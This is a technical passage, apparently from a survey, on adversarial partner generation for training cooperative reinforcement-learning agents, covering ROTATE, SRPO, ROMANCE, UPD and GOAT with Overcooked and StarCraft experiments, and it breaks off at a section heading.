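Lauffer and colleagues don't report any of their restricted adversaries blocking a dispenser, although the definition would have allowed it. The likely reason is that when a manipulator makes success impossible, the adversary gets the same reward whatever it does, so the gradient is zero and the adversary learns nothing. In the game with row F, the manipulator can't train the adversary to sabotage. If the manipulator always plays F, the adversary's policy doesn't change. If it plays A or B even occasionally, E earns less than C or D, and the adversary moves away from E.

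However, the manipulator can stop the adversary from learning to cooperate, and may gain by doing so. An untrained adversary that plays C, D and E equally often gives the evenly mixed agent an average score of 0, while C or D would give it 0.5. A manipulator that wants a low score would therefore do better to play F and keep the adversary from learning. In the earlier version of their paper, Lauffer and colleagues mention that with badly chosen settings, the manipulator's policy sometimes collapsed and earned very little reward. This failure would look like that, but they don't say it was the cause.

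Partner-play offers some protection. If the manipulator provides no useful reward, the adversary learns only from its games with the tested agent, where cooperating earns more reward. Partner-play also breaks the ties that allow handshakes, because if two policies do equally well with the manipulator, the one that treats the tested agent better earns the adversary more total reward. This resembles the game theorists' repair, except that it adds a small chance of meeting one particular partner rather than every possible one.

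The same protection can weaken the attack. An adversary that could tell its two partners apart would earn the most reward by walking counterclockwise with the manipulator and clockwise with the tested agent, which would expose no weakness in the tested agent. The attack in Cramped Room succeeded because the adversary had evidently not learned to do this, and a better-trained adversary might not have revealed the weakness.

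Lauffer and colleagues say they have no guarantee that the method converges to truly rational policies. Its gradient estimates are noisy, so training needs large batches of games. The method is also slower. Adversarial diversity took roughly twice as long as training a single agent, and AD-RPG took about three times as long again. Training time grows in proportion to the number of learning agents, not with the size of the game. Every run finished within a day on one graphics processor.

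A partner can satisfy the rule and still behave unlike anyone who will use the system, as the cook with the 300-timestep ritual does. The rule also excludes partners who behave like real users, which is at least as important a problem for testing. Knott and colleagues' planner, when fitted to recorded human games, paused at about 60 percent of timesteps. Needless pauses lose points with almost any teammate, so a partner like that is nobody's best response if ties don't count. The same is true of a beginner who fetches the wrong ingredient, or a person who stops to think in front of the serving counter. An adversary held strictly to the rule could never imitate any of them, so an agent might withstand its attacks and still fail with ordinary people.

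## What if the adversary must always remain able to succeed?

ROTATE, the training method of Wang and colleagues, doesn't require the adversary to be anyone's best partner, as long as some teammate could still reach a decent score with it. For example, the adversary can be a cook who pauses at most timesteps. Such a cook is nobody's best teammate, but a patient partner can still serve soup with them.

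Wang and colleagues call a partner μ competent if it reaches a set score K with its best-suited teammate:

V(BR(μ), μ) ≥ K

A cook who blocks the serving counter all game fails this test at any K above zero. If K is modest, a slow cook passes, and so does one who pauses in front of the counter for 50 timesteps. The test can also exclude the policy that waits at the serving counter for 300 timesteps, since even its best-suited teammate has little time left to serve soup.

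### A bonus for staying competent

A threshold is awkward to enforce during reinforcement learning, so Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the adversary's reward instead. In the simplest version, which looks only at whole games, the adversary maximises

regret(π, μ) + λ × V(BR(μ), μ)

where regret is the score that the tested agent π missed with this partner, and λ is the competence weight. With λ = 0, this is ordinary regret.

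In the small game where X gives the team 5 points whatever the agent does and Y gives it 1 or 0, an adversary rewarded only for regret chooses Y, which makes it a poor partner. With the bonus, X is worth 5λ to the adversary and Y is worth at most 1 + λ, so the adversary prefers X whenever the bonus's weight, λ, is above 0.25. The team then gets the full 5 points, but the test can't reveal any mistakes because the agent can't make one with X.

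The paper's first theorem gives the competence that a weight guarantees. If μ maximises the objective, then

V(BR(μ), μ) ≥ λ/(λ + 1) × R_max + 1/(λ + 1) × R_min

Here R_max is the highest score any partner can reach with its best-suited teammate, and R_min is the lowest score any partner can hold the tested agent to. If these are 240 and 0, a weight of 1 guarantees that some teammate could score at least 120 with the adversary, and a weight of 3 guarantees at least 180. Guaranteeing a score of at least K requires a weight of at least (K − R_min)/(R_max − K), which is 5 when K is 200.

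The proof starts with a partner that can reach a score of 240. Its regret is at least zero, so its objective is at least 240λ. The adversary's objective must be at least as high. That objective equals (λ + 1) times the adversary's best possible score, minus its score with the tested agent. The score with the tested agent can't be negative here, so (λ + 1) times the adversary's best possible score is at least 240λ.

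### The robot that stops for good

Competence from the start of the game is not enough. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef in a kitchen with a corridor one square wide. The robot cooks well, but if its partner comes too close, it stops for safety and doesn't move again for the rest of the episode. It counts as competent because its best-suited teammate keeps clear of it. But if a clumsier partner triggers the stop, the robot blocks the corridor and nobody can finish a dish.

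Changing the weight λ on the start-of-game bonus cannot remove this behaviour. If the robot can score 240 with its best-suited teammate and 0 with the tested agent, its objective is 240 + 240λ, the most any partner could achieve. A partner with a handshake can reach the same maximum.

ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence throughout the game. Let V_s(π, μ) be the reward that π and μ earn from situation s onwards, and let regret_s be the regret from s onwards. The adversary maximises

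E_X[regret_s] + E_S[regret_s] + λ₁E_X[V_s(BR(μ), μ)] + λ₂E_S[V_s(BR(μ), μ)]

E_X averages over the situations the adversary reaches with the tested agent, and E_S averages over those it reaches with its best-suited teammate. That teammate must now respond as well as possible from any of these situations, including ones it would never have reached by itself.

The invented scores below compare the robot with a cook who walks counterclockwise. The cook can score 200 with the right teammate but only 40 with the tested agent. All competence weights are 1, the robot stops almost immediately with the tested agent, and on average half the game remains.

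| Partner | Objective from the start only | Objective throughout the game |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that stops for good | 240 + 240 = 480 | 0 + 120 + 0 + 120 = 240 |
| Counterclockwise cook | 160 + 200 = 360 | 80 + 80 + 100 + 100 = 360 |

Once the robot has stopped, even the best teammate would score nothing, so the adversary earns no regret or bonus from then on. The counterclockwise cook loses nothing under the new objective, because the right teammate could take over at any point and start scoring.

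The same arrangement discourages handshakes. If the adversary keeps sabotaging after a missed signal, it loses reward when its best-suited teammate takes over. If it accepts the signal and then cooperates with any partner, the tested agent does well when it takes over, and the regret disappears. CoMeDi's mixed-play also changes players partway through a game, but it starts from a random mixture of two partners' moves, while ROTATE uses situations the tested agent reaches.

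The second theorem extends the guarantee to these situations. With Λ = λ₁ + λ₂, the adversary's best possible score, averaged over the situations it visits, is at least

Λ/(Λ + 2) × R_max + 2/(Λ + 2) × R_min

where R_max and R_min are now averages over visited situations too. If R_min is zero, weights of 1 and 1 guarantee half of R_max, and weights of 4 and 4 guarantee 80 percent. The guarantee no longer concerns the start of the game in particular. It is also only an average, so an adversary could still make a few situations hopeless if it stayed cooperative in the rest.

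### The training loop

ROTATE uses the adversary to improve an agent as well as to find its weaknesses. Each round has three steps:

1. The program freezes the agent and trains a new partner on the objective above, along with a best-suited teammate for that partner. Both start from scratch.
2. It adds the new partner to a store.
3. It trains the agent with partners drawn from the whole store, each equally likely.

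In the first step, the partner plays some whole games with the agent and some with its best-suited teammate. In other games, one of those two replaces the other partway through. The agent remembers what has happened in the game, which helps it identify its partner, while the partners respond only to the current state. Wang and colleagues ran 30 rounds on three of their tasks and 20 on the other three.

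The store is meant to stop the agent from forgetting earlier partners. If the agent forgets how to handle a convention, the next adversary can exploit that weakness again. Without the store, the agent scored lower on every task except Asymmetric Advantages, where a cook can work alone. If the agent practised mostly with the hardest partners, it could spend its training on losses it can't avoid, because some of those partners may follow conflicting conventions.

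Changing players partway through a game is harder when they can't see everything, because a player who joins late has no memory of earlier play. Wang and colleagues trained a shared network to predict what was hidden in a version of Level-Based Foraging where players see only the squares within two steps. It correctly identified hidden food about 42 percent of the time and the teammate's position about 36 percent, compared with 9 percent for random guesses. With these predictions, ROTATE reached 0.89 of the achievable score, against 0.70 for CoMeDi.

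### A game with a button for sabotage

To test whether the objective prevents sabotage, Wang and colleagues built a game in which either player can sabotage the team. Two players choose H, T or S at each of five timesteps, and both can see all earlier moves. H and T offer two ways to cooperate. If either player chooses S, the team loses a point and the game ends at once.

As long as neither player chooses S, the players have four possible pairs of moves at each timestep, so the game has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 positions from which play continues. Two players who always make the same moves visit only five of them. Under ordinary regret, the adversary has no reason to cooperate in the other 336.

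The researchers checked how often the last partner from each method would choose S in each position. ROTATE's partner almost never chose S in any position. The partner trained with ordinary regret was almost certain to choose it in more than a third of the positions.

They also varied the competence weights. With the start-of-game version of the bonus, the average sabotage probability was still 0.21 even at a weight of 5. With the version that covers the whole game, λ₁ = 3 alone reduced it to zero, while λ₂ = 5 alone left it at 0.08. We would expect this from the robot example, since λ₁ rewards competence in the situations that the adversary reaches with the tested agent.

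The start-of-game bonus reduced sabotage somewhat, although in theory it doesn't penalize a perfect saboteur. This is possibly because a partner still in training makes mistakes, so a habit of choosing S also spoils games with its own teammate.

### Two definitions of sabotage

Wang and colleagues define sabotage as a property of the adversary's objective. The robot might stop because its designers put safety first, or because stopping increases the regret it is rewarded for, and only the second counts as sabotage. An objective encourages sabotage if it rewards the adversary for reaching situations from which no teammate could achieve a decent score. Lowering the tested agent's score isn't sabotage in itself. The researchers want a competent adversary to do this, because it means the adversary has found a convention that the agent doesn't know.

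Lauffer and colleagues also attribute sabotage to the objective, but they require the adversary to be a best response to some partner, judged from the start of the game. Neither condition implies the other, as two examples show.

The robot can satisfy the best-response rule. With a teammate who always keeps its distance, the safety stop never happens, so the robot is a best response to that teammate if it otherwise cooks as well as possible. It still fails the competence test in every situation after a stop.

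The reverse case comes from the one-move game in which D scores 0.9 if the agent plays A and −1 if it plays B. C scores 1 against A and 0 against B, so D is never a best response. But a teammate who plays A scores 0.9 with D, so D is competent at any threshold up to 0.9.

If the agent always plays B in this game, ROTATE's objective is worth 2 × 1.9 + 0.9Λ to an adversary who plays D and 2 × 1 + Λ to one who plays C, where Λ is the sum of the two competence weights. The adversary therefore prefers D when Λ is below 18. Lauffer and colleagues count this as self-sabotage, but under the competence test it is a legitimate way to expose an agent that can't adapt.

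The choice depends on which partners testers must not miss. Unlike the best-response rule, the competence test admits people who needlessly give up reward, up to a limit set by the weights.

### Results in the kitchens

ROTATE had the highest average score with unfamiliar teammates on all of the six tasks except Asymmetric Advantages. However, its small lead over CoMeDi in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues estimated the probability that a ROTATE run would beat a CoMeDi run with a random teammate, and the range of uncertainty included 50% for both tasks.

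The table compares ROTATE with the best competing method in each kitchen when the partner is a human proxy. Scores are again fractions of the proxy's score with a copy of itself. COLE, one of the other methods, repeatedly trains a new policy to work with the existing policies that are hardest to cooperate with.

| Layout | ROTATE | Best of the other six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.84 | 0.86 (CoMeDi) |
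| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.70 | 0.73 (worst-case training) |
| Counter Circuit | 0.87 | 0.89 (CoMeDi and PAIRED) |
| Coordination Ring | 0.68 | 0.67 (COLE) |
| Forced Coordination | 0.61 | 0.57 (CoMeDi) |

ROTATE never fell below 0.61, while each of the other methods dropped to 0.50 or lower in at least one layout. This consistency is the best argument for ROTATE, since it scored highest in only two of the five layouts, and narrowly. The proxies perform poorly in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, so a high fraction there doesn't mean that many soups were delivered.

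It is less clear how much of this comes from measuring competence throughout the game. When Wang and colleagues trained agents with ordinary regret, ROTATE beat them on every task except Asymmetric Advantages. Adding the start-of-game bonus narrowed the gap on four of the six tasks. Sabotage like the robot's may therefore be rarer in these kitchens than in the five-step game, which the researchers designed to make such sabotage easy.

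A later comparison is less favourable to adversaries in general. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library whose corresponding author also led the ROTATE study, tried up to 140 settings for each method on each task and controlled the amount of training. Its five tasks were two kitchens, two sizes of Level-Based Foraging and a small version of Hanabi. No method did best on every task, but the strongest overall were ROTATE, CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play. Fictitious Co-Play uses no adversary. It trains ordinary self-play teams from different random starting points, saves copies at several stages of training, and has the agent practise with all of them. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier studies may have underrated such simple methods because they controlled training less strictly.

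### How competent should the adversary be?

Raising the competence weights makes the adversary easier to work with, so the agent's score with its training partners tends to rise. Its score with unfamiliar teammates doesn't always rise too. Moderate weights gave the best results with unfamiliar teammates in Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, while higher weights did better in Level-Based Foraging, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring.

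In Counter Circuit, then, a partner can be too helpful to teach the agent much. Wang and colleagues give no rule for predicting the right weights, and the weights they chose by tuning differ greatly: 2 and 4 in Counter Circuit, 10 and 10 in Coordination Ring, and 9 and 0 in Asymmetric Advantages.

High weights also limit which weaknesses the adversary can expose. If R_min is zero, the Counter Circuit weights guarantee 75 percent of the best possible score. One scripted cook in the researchers' test set only fetches onions, and the most that any teammate scored with it in that kitchen was 95 points, compared with 213 for the strongest test partner. An adversary held to 75 percent could hardly play like the onion cook, even though people sometimes do stick to one job.

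### When the best teammate is only an estimate

ROTATE trains a teammate for each partner and treats that teammate's score as the best possible with that partner. If the teammate has learned badly, both the regret and the competence bonus will be wrong.

There are signs of this in the results. True regret can't be negative, but in Asymmetric Advantages the estimate stayed below zero after the eighth round. The agent was doing better with each new partner than the teammate trained specially for that partner did. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the agent's growing skill and partly to too little training in each round. A tester could not tell from these figures whether the agent had no weaknesses or the search was too short.

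To check the estimates, the researchers took five stored partners from Counter Circuit and trained new teammates for them with twice as much practice. The new teammates scored only 0.9 points higher on average, but individual differences ranged from 29 points lower to 23 points higher. The highest regret in each round was typically 25 to 50 points, so an error of that size could create or hide much of a weakness. In Level-Based Foraging, the differences were negligible.

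*JaxAHT* found a more consistent bias in the scores it used for evaluation. Agents that had practised with many partners sometimes outscored a teammate trained for one partner alone, so training from scratch had given too low an estimate of the best possible score. The paper suggests starting the training from an agent that already cooperates well. This might also reduce the computing ROTATE needs, since training two new players from scratch in every round takes a lot of it.

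Another way to avoid the problem is to stop estimating regret. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* generates partners during training and selects them by how much the agent can learn from them. It reports better results than both methods that use a stored population of partners and methods that don't, in Level-Based Foraging, Overcooked and the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge.

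The theorems describe an adversary that has maximised its objective, but trained partners can fall short of that. In Level-Based Foraging, 2 of the 30 stored partners did nothing and scored zero with everyone. In Counter Circuit, stored partners averaged 140.6 points with their own teammates, about two thirds of the 213 that the strongest test partner reached.

Wang and colleagues looked for handshakes by replacing more and more of the best-suited teammate's moves with random ones. A partner that relied on a signal should suddenly stop cooperating once the noise garbled it. In Counter Circuit, the average score instead fell gradually, to 136.0 with 20 percent random moves and 102.3 with 50 percent. But averaging over all the partners could hide sudden drops if they came at different noise levels.

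The researchers also say they have not proved that competent adversaries make better training partners. Their theorems show only that the bonus keeps the adversary competent, and the evidence that the bonus is useful comes from the experiments.

When they sorted the Counter Circuit partners by behaviour and watched a typical game from each group, they found six conventions and no blocking or hoarding. Some partners specialised in onions, one received onions and delivered the soup, and others worked mostly alone. One of the onion specialists put its onions on the central counter, walked round, and picked them up from the other side. It still counts as competent by this test, which allows any behaviour, however odd, as long as the soup gets made.

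## What if the adversary may depart only slightly from an ordinary partner?

Strange partners can pass ROTATE's competence test. A more direct way to avoid them is to start from an ordinary partner and let the adversary change that partner's behaviour only slightly. Researchers have done this by penalizing the adversary for each change, by limiting how many actions or teammates it can corrupt, and by building partners from the agent's own policy.

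### Charging the adversary for each departure

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) trains each agent with an imagined adversary in place of its real partner. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward but is penalized for behaving differently from the real partner. An agent trained this way is strategically risk-averse, meaning it guards against other players' choices rather than chance events in the environment.

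The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the real partner takes action a with probability q(a), and the adversary takes it with probability p(a), then

KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a))

where the sum covers every action. The divergence is zero when the two behave identically, and it grows as the adversary favours actions the partner rarely takes. The adversary chooses p to minimise

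(agent's average reward with p) + (1/τ) × KL(p, q)

The lowest value the adversary can reach is the agent's risk-adjusted value. Raising τ, the agent's risk aversion, reduces the adversary's penalty for departing from an ordinary partner, so the agent prepares for worse partners.

Suppose a partner serves a soup with probability 0.9, for a reward of 1, and idles with probability 0.1, for a reward of 0. The best adversary multiplies each action's probability by e^(−τ × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 1, the weight on serving falls from 0.9 to 0.33 while the weight on idling stays at 0.1, so the adversary idles 0.1/0.43 = 23 percent of the time. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for calculating the risk-adjusted value directly, which here is −(1/τ) × ln(0.9e^(−τ)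 + 0.1).

| Risk aversion τ | How often the adversary idles | Average reward | Penalty | Risk-adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | Almost 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

As τ grows without limit, the value falls to 0, the worst this partner ever does.

The adversary can't take an action that the real partner never takes, whatever the value of τ, because the divergence would be infinite. But a tiny probability does little to prevent an action. If the partner idles one time in a thousand, an adversary at τ = 10 still idles 96 percent of the time. Qu and colleagues' method also rewards agents for varied behaviour, which keeps the probability of every action above zero. So in practice the adversary can take any action, subject to the divergence penalty.

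In a longer game, the adversary's penalty adds up over every timestep. Suppose the real partner pauses in 10 percent of timesteps, wherever it is standing. At τ = 10, the penalty for each deliberate pause is 0.23 points, so standing at the serving counter for a whole 400-timestep game brings a penalty of about 92. If that takes the team from 240 points to zero, the adversary gains far more than it loses, and sabotage is again worthwhile. At τ = 1, the penalty for the same blockade would be 921 points, more than the adversary could gain. It could still benefit from blocking the counter for eight timesteps, like the person who stops to think there, if that lost the team a 20-point soup.

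How far the adversary departs from an ordinary partner therefore depends on τ. The right value depends on the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the adversary as doubling τ. Qu and colleagues used 10 in their version of Overcooked and 0.01 in a small version of Hanabi.

### Why a cautious agent does its share

Qu and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent free-riding, where one player leaves the work to the other. Their games give players a shared reward but penalize each one for its own effort, so they are not cooperative games in the strict sense used here.

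In one example, both players receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. A player who works is sure of 0.6. A player who idles while its partner works 90 percent of the time gets 0.9 on average, so an ordinary agent idles. The worst the partner can do is stop working, which would leave an agent that idles with 0, while one that works would still get 0.6. In the table above, a risk-averse agent values idling at 0.84 when τ = 1, so it still idles, but at only 0.23 when τ = 10, so it works. It switches at about τ = 3.4 if we leave out the reward for varied behaviour.

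Qu and colleagues prove a general version for symmetric two-player games. In an equilibrium, neither player would gain by changing its policy alone. With enough risk aversion, the two players' costs differ by at most a chosen amount in every remaining equilibrium.

Caution can even raise both players' rewards. In another example, two robots push an object towards a target that takes a total force of 1 to reach, and each loses reward for its own effort. Ordinary robots push with an average force of one third each and fall short. At τ = 1, with the weight on varied behaviour also set to 1, each pushes with a force of 0.4, which is the best amount for both. Pushing harder than that moves the object closer to the target, but the extra effort lowers their rewards by more than the progress raises them.

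For larger games, the researchers built an algorithm called Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), which gives every agent its own adversary. The agent plays with this adversary and learns to increase its own reward, while the adversary learns to reduce that reward without straying far from the real partner's current policy. The real partner is also learning, so the policy the adversary must stay close to keeps changing. Training takes about twice as long as ordinary reinforcement learning with the same amount of play.

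The researchers tested SRPO in a simplified kitchen where two cooks carry onions to a pot. The team gets 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for delivering it, but each cook loses 0.2 points for every move and 2 for every collision. In all 30 runs of ordinary training, one cook learned to avoid moving and let the other do the work. When the researchers paired cooks from different runs, they often put two inactive cooks together, and the team did badly. Free-riding disappeared as the researchers raised τ in SRPO, and at τ = 10 both cooks contributed. These cooks scored higher with their own teammates than the ordinary cooks did, and they scored about as well with unfamiliar teammates as with their own.

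Fictitious Co-Play did not solve the problem. Its 30 saved practice partners behaved much alike, and the agent learned to free-ride on them.

In this kitchen, a single cook can do the whole job, so an agent whose adversary idles can still learn to earn points, which would be impossible in Forced Coordination. The simplified kitchen also penalizes each cook for moving, which standard Overcooked does not do, and this gives cooks a reason to free-ride. The experiment is good evidence that SRPO stops agents from relying too much on their partners, but weaker evidence that it prepares them for different conventions.

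### Chasing, delivering and debating

In Tag, two chasers share a reward when either of them catches a runner. SRPO's chasers did slightly worse than ordinary ones with the teammate and runner they had trained with. They did better with unfamiliar teammates, and their performance dropped much less when the runner was new. Gonzales and colleagues, who study a related method, also find a trade-off between average reward and robustness.

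Qu and colleagues also trained warehouse robots in teams of four and then tested them in teams of ten. The ordinary robots collided more and delivered less as the team grew. The SRPO robots coped better with the larger team, and performed no worse than the ordinary robots in teams of four.

The last experiment used pairs of small language models (0.5 to 4 billion parameters) that debated school maths problems. Each model first answered alone. In each of two further rounds, it saw both answers and could revise its own. In SRPO training, the adversary was a debating partner that learned to mislead the model. The researchers then paired models that had trained separately and counted a problem as solved only if both final answers were right.

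SRPO raised this score in all six pairings, by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest gain, from 71.0 to 84.8 percent, was in the pairing of a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one. When only one model was right after the first round, the SRPO pairs more often ended with both right and less often with both wrong. The models also did better with a partner that came from another model family and had received no debate training, and their own accuracy rose by 1.65 to 8.49 points.

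Training takes a lot of compute, so Qu and colleagues ran it only once per setting. Their reported uncertainty ranges come from repeating the evaluation, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The consistent direction of the gains is encouraging, but the smaller ones could easily be luck.

### A budget of corrupted actions

A simpler limit is to leave the partner's policy unchanged and let the adversary override it up to a fixed number of times. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this limit in battles from the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit of a team. At any timestep, the adversary can force a unit to take the action with the lowest value by the unit's own estimates. The researchers capped this at K times per battle to keep the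 team from being "entirely destroyed".

The attacker only has to learn whom to attack and when. Without a penalty, it tends to use up its budget at the start of the battle, so Yuan and colleagues penalise it for attacking too readily. They also keep an archive of attackers. In each round, the program picks attackers that have done a lot of damage, trains them further, and adds the new versions to the archive if they attack at different moments or choose different victims than the attackers already there. In this method, called ROMANCE, the cooperative agents train against attackers from the archive.

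The table shows the percentage of battles won by an ordinary team and a ROMANCE team on a map with five units per side. The ROMANCE team had trained with a budget of eight.

| Attack | Ordinary team | ROMANCE team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 97.9 |
| Random attacks | 78.8 | 89.1 |
| Trained attacker, 6 actions | 59.2 | 89.9 |
| Trained attacker, 8 actions | 26.7 | 81.6 |
| Trained attacker, 10 actions | 12.2 | 66.7 |
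| Trained attacker, 14 actions | 2.8 | 41.5 |

Random attacks did far less harm than trained ones, so it matters a great deal which agent is attacked and when. The ROMANCE team's results show that the ordinary team could have avoided many of its defeats. On another map, an attacker lured one unit away from the group. The ordinary team continued its assault, while the ROMANCE team fell back and waited for the missing unit. But even the ROMANCE team lost more than half its battles once the budget reached 14, so its robustness was partly specific to the budget it had trained with.

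A budget limits how often the adversary interferes, not how much harm it does. An adversary with a budget of three can ruin a game of Hanabi for any teammate by misplaying three cards, and in Wang and colleagues' sabotage game, a budget of one is enough. An adversarial cook that may misbehave for only eight timesteps can't block the serving counter all game, but it could put a wrong ingredient in the pot. Testers therefore need to know which single actions are irreversible before choosing a budget.

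A team that survives one kind of attack within a budget may not survive another. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks one team member, then those that come to help it. Teams trained against attacks on a single member were still vulnerable to this, because their defence relied on the helpers.

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how many teammates can be attacked. At the start of each battle, a program picks a random group of units, never more than half the team. It hides this group and the rest of the team from each other. At some timesteps, it also makes the group take actions that reveal as little as possible about what the others are doing, which often means retreating. The attacks become more frequent only when the team is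 winning often enough.

Teams trained against earlier attacks, including Wolfpack, did much worse under this one. The number of units attacked also mattered. On the five-unit map, the best limit was one, while an eight-unit team could learn with up to four under attack. When too many units were attacked, the attack became too severe for the team to learn from, which the limit was meant to prevent. A limit like this also makes little sense for a pair, such as two cooks in a kitchen, because half the team is the tested agent's only partner.

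These attacks target a team whose members trained together, and each member goes back to its usual behaviour when the attack stops. They can show whether the team recovers from a teammate's lapse, but not how an agent would cope with a partner who has always done things differently.

### Mixing the agent with random behaviour

*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* describes partners that, at each timestep, act at random with probability ε and otherwise do what the agent itself would do in their place. An earlier method, E3T, fixes ε by hand, usually at 0.5. Unsupervised Partner Design (UPD) draws a new ε between 0 and 1 for each partner. It also gives some partners a lasting preference for certain random actions, such as pausing or stepping left.

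UPD plays ten games with each candidate partner and keeps the partners whose scores vary most, rather than training partners to hurt the agent. A partner that always ruins the game has a variance of zero, and so does one with which the agent always gets the maximum score. The variance is highest when half the games score zero and half reach the maximum. Selecting for variance removes the incentive for sabotage, and partners can't develop a handshake because they never learn anything of their own.

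However, variance can be high because of luck rather than difficulty. A partner that tossed a coin before each game and blocked the serving counter on heads would get a very high rating, though the agent could learn nothing from the blocked games. Regret would be zero if the agent cooked perfectly in the others. This is less of a problem for UPD's partners because they make a fresh random choice at every timestep, so they are unlikely to block the counter for long unless they strongly prefer to pause.

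The researchers tested the agents with unfamiliar partners in the five original Overcooked layouts. These partners included planners, scripted cooks, agents trained to be incompatible, and partners that moved at random or stood still. The table gives average scores over the five layouts.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Self-play | 40.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 45.2 |
| MEP (practises with 48 varied partners) | 67.8 |
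| E3T | 76.8 |
| UPD without action preferences | 85.6 |
| UPD without selection by variance | 90.0 |
| UPD | 94.4 |

UPD keeps most of its lead over E3T when partners are chosen without regard to variance. Selecting partners by variance added 17 points in Asymmetric Advantages, but no more than 3 in any other layout. The variety of partners therefore seems to matter more than finding the hardest useful ones. The test also favors UPD somewhat, because UPD's own method can produce partners that move at random or hardly move at all.

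Early in training, the selected partners tended to favour one direction, such as right, and later they favoured the opposite one. The researchers suspect that a partner who breaks the agent's expectations makes the scores more variable. If so, the method finds some conflicts between conventions without being programmed to look for them. Still, a cook with a bias towards stepping left differs from one who competently goes round the kitchen the other way. The researchers acknowledge that their partners vary only in competence and simple action preferences, not in their intentions or goals.

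### Close to the training partner, far from people

All these limits measure the adversary's distance from a partner used in training, and real people may be far from that partner. Suppose a trained partner pauses at only 1 percent of timesteps, compared with about 60 percent for Knott and colleagues' human-fitted planner. If the two choose their other actions in the same proportions, the KL divergence between them is about 2.1 per timestep. In the serving example above, an adversary that always idles has a divergence of 2.3. By this measure, a person who pauses a normal amount is almost as extreme as a partner who does nothing.

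The measure can also rank partners in the wrong order. Imagine that the trained partner in the Coordination Ring walks clockwise, pauses in 10 percent of timesteps and steps counterclockwise in 1 percent. At τ = 10, an adversary that blocks the serving counter by standing still for a 400-timestep game incurs a penalty of about 92 points. One that cooks while taking 200 counterclockwise steps incurs the same penalty. The adversary will choose the blockade because it does more harm, although a tester would learn far more from the counterclockwise cook. Lowering τ rules out both. A model of human play might be a better starting point, since people walk in both directions, but the result would then depend on how good that model is.

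UPD offers some evidence that practice partners who stay close to the agent can still help it learn to work with people. Twelve participants played 144 games in Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, with agents trained with self-play, MEP, E3T and UPD. They scored significantly more with the UPD agent than with any other, and found it more adaptive and less frustrating. The study was small, and it compared training methods without checking whether UPD's practice partners resembled the participants. MEP and E3T also ranked differently with people than with artificial partners, which shows that success with artificial partners is an unreliable guide to success with people.

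## What if the adversary can only imitate known cooperative play?

Limiting how far an adversary may depart from one partner helps little if that partner is unlike real people. Researchers can instead record many cooperative partners, train a model to imitate all of them, and let the adversary choose only which imitation the agent plays with next. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) call this Generative Online Adversarial Training (GOAT) in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models*. Chaudhary and colleagues presented a later version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

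### One model, many partners

GOAT builds on GAMMA (Liang et al., 2024). Earlier methods trained an agent with a fixed set of partners, but Liang and colleagues argued that no practical set could cover every strategy in a complicated task. They instead trained a variational autoencoder, a generative model made of two neural networks.

The first network, the encoder, reads a recorded game and summarises how one of the cooks played in a short code, z. In GOAT the code is a list of 16 numbers. The second network, the decoder, takes the code and everything that has happened in the game so far, and gives a probability for each action the cook might take next. Training maximises

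Σ ln p(aₜ | z, history) − β × KL(q(z | game), N(0, I))

The first term is higher when the decoder gives a high probability to each action aₜ that the cook took. An action given probability 1 adds 0, and an action given probability 0.5 adds −0.69.

In the second term, q is the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to this game, and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution, in which each number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The penalty packs the codes of all the recorded games around zero, so that a randomly drawn code should land near a real game's code. Too small a β may leave gaps between the codes, while too large a β leaves them with little information, so the partners all play alike. The researchers raised β gradually and saved several versions of the model.

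After training, only the decoder is needed. Given a code, it plays a whole game as one partner. A code between two recorded styles may produce a mixture of them. GAMMA draws a random code for each game and trains the agent with the resulting partner.

### Letting an adversary choose the code

Random codes include many partners that the agent can already handle. GOAT freezes the decoder and adds an adversary, a small network that turns a random code z into a new code z′. In each round of training:

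1. The program draws z, and the adversary converts it to z′.
2. The frozen decoder turns z′ into a partner μ.
3. The partner plays with a copy of itself and scores V(μ, μ).
4. The partner plays with the agent π and scores V(π, μ).
5. The adversary learns to increase V(μ, μ) − V(π, μ), and the agent learns to reduce it.

The agent cannot affect the copy's game, so in the last step it only learns to score more with μ. The difference is a version of regret that uses the partner's copy in place of the partner's best-suited teammate.

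The adversary learns by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a choice more likely if it led to an above-average reward. The adversary never sees the kitchen or controls an action. Once it has chosen a code, it can't respond to anything the agent does, although the partner can.

At the start of training, the adversary's codes covered the same region as GAMMA's random ones. Later the adversary concentrated on one region for a while, then moved to another, presumably because the agent had learned to cope with the first. Training one agent took about a day.

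### The partner in the corner

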